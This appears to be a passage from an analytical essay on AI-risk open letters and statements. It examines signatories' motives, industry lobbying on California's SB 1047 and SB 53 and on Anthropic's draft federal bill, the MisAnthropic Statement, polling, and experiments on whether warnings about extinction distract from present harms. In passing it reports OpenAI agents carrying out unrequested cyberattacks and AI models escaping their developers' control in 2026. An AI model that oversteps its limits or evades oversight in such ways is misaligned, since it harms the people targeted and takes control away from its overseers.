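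Sincere signatories can nevertheless be useful to insincere ones. The economist Bruce Yandle described how preachers and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the preachers out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition for a day. Bengio's sincerity is therefore weak evidence about Altman's motives, which are in turn no reason to discount Bengio.

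A bad motive does not make a claim false. However, CAIS gave no evidence apart from the names, so the signers' motives matter more than they would if it had offered an argument that readers could check. By Goldman's measure, an executive's signature is not evidence if he would have signed whether or not the risk was real. Such a signature should not change our estimate of the risk in either direction.

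Defenders of the executives reply that people do not usually disparage their own products. Similarly, courts give extra weight to statements against interest because few people say something damaging to themselves unless they believe it. But this argument holds only if the speaker expected to lose something. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei didn't give up any product, training run or revenue by signing the extinction statement, and if Merchant was right about the marketing, they gained from signing.

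Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to be free to speak about AI's dangers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote of it and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Fortune (2026) reported. He said staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. That theory also suggests an answer to Whittaker and to PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, which questioned how the signatories could be serious when they kept building AI. Someone who believes that others will build AI anyway can fear it and still hurry to build it, though that belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep going.

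The State of AI, a small news site, argued that Anthropic's warnings had helped the company commercially at no risk to it, but that the risk factors in a prospectus for a stock market listing are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy the shares. In *How do you price the end of the world?*, Semafor's reporters tried drafting such risk factors. The first gave "no guarantee" that the company's products would not trigger the collapse of civilisation. A prospectus is still an imperfect test of whether a company believes its warnings, because companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

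### What the companies lobbied for

The leading companies mostly did not support burdensome rules when legislators offered them, which suggests they had not warned of extinction to obtain such rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI and Google, whose leaders had signed CAIS's extinction statement a year earlier, opposed it, as did Meta, whose leaders had not signed. Anthropic asked for amendments that softened the bill, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

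SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not. It had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's, and that spring it had asked the White House for federal pre-emption, a national law or policy that overrides the states' own. Amodei publicly opposed the most sweeping version of pre-emption, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

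The companies' conduct on open-weight models is even harder to reconcile with Ng's account. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed a letter in July 2026, led by Nvidia's chief executive, that urged Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Its refusal could be expected equally from a company protecting its business and from one that thinks a dangerous model can't be recalled after release.

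The evidence on Musk's motives is mixed. He incorporated his AI company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter. After the letter was published, the Los Angeles Times mentioned reports that he was backing a ChatGPT competitor called "TruthGPT". A pause would have stopped the leading developer while he assembled a team, so Spinellis's suspicion fits him well. Yet in 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI. FLI's staff drafted the letter in consultation with Bengio and Russell, so Musk's motives explain little about it.

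The best evidence of regulatory capture came from Anthropic, the company with the strongest record of supporting regulation. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also pre-empt some state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a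 dangerous model than it is now.

A month earlier, FLI and CAIS's lobbying arm had signed the letter, published by ARI, that asked senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The organisers of the 2023 statements and one of their best-known signatories were therefore asking Congress for different things.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill shows what terms a company would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. *Anthropic CEO Says Team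 Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in December Amodei acknowledged mistakes and said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had exceeded its task and that he had not read the text himself.

This record supports the broad charge of regulatory capture, that companies try to shape regulation to suit themselves. It gives much less support to the specific claim that in 2023 they spread fear to obtain costly rules that would crush small competitors. OpenAI and Google usually wanted lighter rules, and public fear of extinction does little to help a company get them.

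### Amodei's essay and Karpf's answer

In September 2026, Amodei addressed the accusations of "hype" and "regulatory capture" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The title echoes a phrase from the AI employees' statement, which he had signed in July. He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

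His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

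Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not require it to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the proposal does not go against Anthropic's interest. He also thought that the pause FLI proposed in spring 2023 had "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. FLI's critics had said something similar about those models, but Amodei had signed the extinction statement that same spring.

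The political communication scholar Dave Karpf replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and wants the government to make its rivals do the testing it already does. He doubts that the evaluators could be independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government sends them and can impose fines, he argues, but evaluators whom a company lets in, and who earn a fraction of what its engineers earn, will end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

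Amodei asked governments to require the same access at other companies, so he was not relying on goodwill alone. But the leaked draft bill supports part of Karpf's worry, because it would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Whether the proposals favour Anthropic is a poor test of Amodei's sincerity, because a company would want rivals to adopt its practices if it believed they were safer or if it wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, include a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Such a limit would bind Anthropic, but if Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, it might also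 help the company stay ahead.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the coalition, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that CAIS organised it. Three years earlier, CAIS had presented Amodei's signature as a reason to take the risk of extinction seriously.

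Hendrycks signed for CAIS. Max Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI also signed, as did Tribe and McKibben, who had signed the extinction statement, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had criticised it. Hendrycks said the signatories "disagree on almost everything", and they include campaigners for a pause as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

The critics had thus published their own list of eminent signatories, with the same weaknesses as the 2023 lists. It included three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and two novelists, none of whom has special knowledge of Anthropic's safety practices. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The breadth of the coalition makes a shared commercial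 motive unlikely, but the signatories may have different reasons to dislike Anthropic.

Readers can check some of the accusations without relying on who signed the statements. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its promises to pause unilaterally. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said then that the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the argument for the change was that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall risk. CAIS answered that each loosened commitment speeds up the race and so encourages further loosening. Amodei's more general defence, which he repeated in his November essay, is that the size of the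 risk depends on how people build AI, so it matters that careful people build it.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed, considers that defence insufficient. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances. His complaint about Amodei's public statements is nearly the opposite of the hype charge. He writes that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

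## Did the statements change public and policy attention?

Many signatories hoped mainly to draw attention to AI's dangers, which did get far more attention in 2023 than before. It is hard to say how much of that attention the statements caused, because so much else happened around the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the pause letter. On 29 March, when the letter had just become public, Time published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for shutting down AI development altogether. A reporter asked about his article at a White House briefing the next day. Hinton left Google in early May, about four weeks before CAIS published the extinction statement.

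Newspaper coverage of the risks probably also led researchers to sign, by making it easier to voice concern in public. A rise in coverage around the time of a statement is therefore weak evidence by itself that the statement caused it. Polls from just before and just after a statement are better evidence, as are documents in which officials explain what they are responding to.

### Searches and polls

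*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) calls the extinction statement the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for AI risk. Yet its search data show that few people looked up "AI extinction" after either statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. These figures are evidence against a lasting surge of public curiosity, but they are poor evidence about persuasion, because people can read about a statement and be persuaded by it without searching for anything.

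The think tank Rethink Priorities polled Americans soon after each statement. In April 2023, it asked 2,444 adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research and estimated that 51% of Americans would support one and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had found more support, between 58% and 61%, using different versions of its question. One version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, but the number seems to have made little difference, since support varied by no more than three points across the versions. Rethink Priorities' question mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed.

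On 2 and 3 June, days after CAIS published the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

Agreement with a sentence does not show that the sentence changed anyone's mind, since many of these people might have agreed a year earlier. People can also easily call something a priority when they don't have to give up anything for it. In the April poll, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

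The two polls can be compared on one question, which asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Hinton's departure and the extinction statement both came between the April poll and the June poll. The share of people who worried at most a little fell from 71% to 68%. If you picked one person at random from each poll, the person from June would be more worried 52% of the time, counting ties as half. No change would give 50%. There was no sudden alarm, though a slower effect could have come later.

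The June respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, three times the median AI researcher's estimate for a similarly bad outcome in Grace and colleagues' survey. This is weak evidence of public alarm, because in April only 22% of respondents called extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. The most common answer in June was about 1%, and Rethink Priorities warned that people may not grasp what their percentages imply.

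Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36% said that other priorities, often climate change, mattered more; 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction; and 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups expected humans to stay in control or stressed AI's benefits. Several objected mainly to the comparison with risks such as nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The comparison made the statement memorable but may also have lost it some support. None of the themes concerned the signatories' motives, although the question was about the statement, not its signatories.

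By 2025, concern about AI was widespread but still not urgent for most people. In June of that year, Trippenbach and colleagues reported results from a survey of about 2,000 people each in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships.

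In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives, but they did not test these explanations.

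This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still move people. The researchers also only asked respondents to judge messages, and did not check whether they later signed a petition or called a representative. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have reason to find out what works, but also a professional interest in the kind of campaigns they recommend.

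### Which officials cited the statements?

Expert statements can influence governments without mobilising the public. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published an open letter responding to FLI's pause letter. They thought parts of it were too alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked US President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit.

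Leaders quoted the extinction statement, which was short enough to fit into a speech. Von der Leyen read out the whole sentence in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, quoted it on 26 October, a week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at that point.

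Both leaders found the statement useful enough to cite, but it may not have changed their plans. The Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before CAIS published the statement, and Downing Street's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The three executives may have influenced him more by meeting him than by signing the statement.

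In Washington, the evidence that the statements influenced policymakers is their timing and their similarity to later policy. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, before the extinction statement. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with computation above a set threshold. This requirement resembled FLI's proposals on computing power, but US export controls on chips already used measures of computing power, and neither the commitments nor the order cited either statement. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

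At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not use the word "extinction".

No lab paused, so the pause letter failed in its central request. In May 2023, during the six months FLI had asked for, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early version of the letter and did not present this as a response to FLI's request.

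### What governments did after the 2026 statement

In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI. Some government safety work was already under way. Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary review of AI models, and Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that the review began on 2 July, almost four weeks before the statement. On 5 August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described secret safety measures that the White House was working on with AI companies. The escapes mentioned in the headline are enough to explain these measures, although the timing would also fit a response to the employees.

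Governments responded more openly in September, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) attributed Trump's refusal of a slowdown to competition with China and expected little from a divided Congress. China did not offer to slow down either. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused US organisations of "fearmongering", although China's minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

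Within weeks, though, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, both on 29 September. Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The executives' appeals, that summer's incidents of AI models escaping control, and the midterm elections about a month away may each have contributed to both decisions.

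John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In September OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators. But TechRadar pointed out in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody involved had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

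### The distraction argument

The *Nature* editorial that Price answered made one version of the distraction argument. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

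Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the extinction statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine. They argued that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would take attention from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers, and from problems outside AI such as climate change. They reasoned that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and public debate tends to settle on a few subjects because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention.

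They also thought that some remedies would conflict. Limiting the open release of models might help contain a dangerous system, but could make it harder to achieve transparency or prevent monopolies. They supported some research on extinction risk and objected only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a vice-president at Google, so the company had senior people on both sides of the question.

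Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they advocate self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their legislation on possible future systems.

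The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the growth more simply. Technology executives were powerful in policy debates long before they discussed extinction. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms. The philosophers conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at FLI.

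Their case is good against the four effects but weaker against the Noema essay, whose main point was that time and attention are limited. They answer that more attention to one risk does not always mean less for another, but concede that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, helps with a present harm but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Much of their evidence comes from 2023. Google searches for Meredith Whittaker and the AI Now Institute, both known for their work on present harms, rose after that spring. In August the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The best counterexample is Bletchley, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects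 related to existential risk and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers replied that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

Interest in AI of every kind grew after ChatGPT, so all of these indicators could show growing attention to present harms even if warnings of extinction held it back. A regression on the search data controls for general interest in AI, and most of the estimated effects of interest in existential risk are indistinguishable from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in that interest is associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. But these estimates rely on the assumption that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

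### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024, with 10,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

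Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the New York Times. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

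The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed average ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

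Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were statistically significant. The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. In Study 1 they also made immediate harm seem more plausible, which is the opposite of distracting people from it. In Study 3, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

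The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is what the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051), so Study 2 alone doesn't justify dismissing it. But the drop did not recur in Study 3. The 95% confidence interval for that study's effect, estimated from the published p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so a difference between the countries could explain the different results.

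These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care much less about AI's present harms. They do not test the scarcity that Richards and colleagues described, because participants can give every risk a high rating, while institutions have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction has one less day for facial recognition, and a foundation that funds work on one risk has less money for others. To test for this effect, researchers would need records of hearings, staff time and grants, and some way to estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

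Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who gave the warning, although the 2023 statements depended on their signatories to persuade. An experiment could test this by showing one group the extinction statement with its best-known signatories and another group the statement alone. Both groups would then divide a fixed budget among AI's present harms, the risk of extinction from AI, and problems unrelated to AI.
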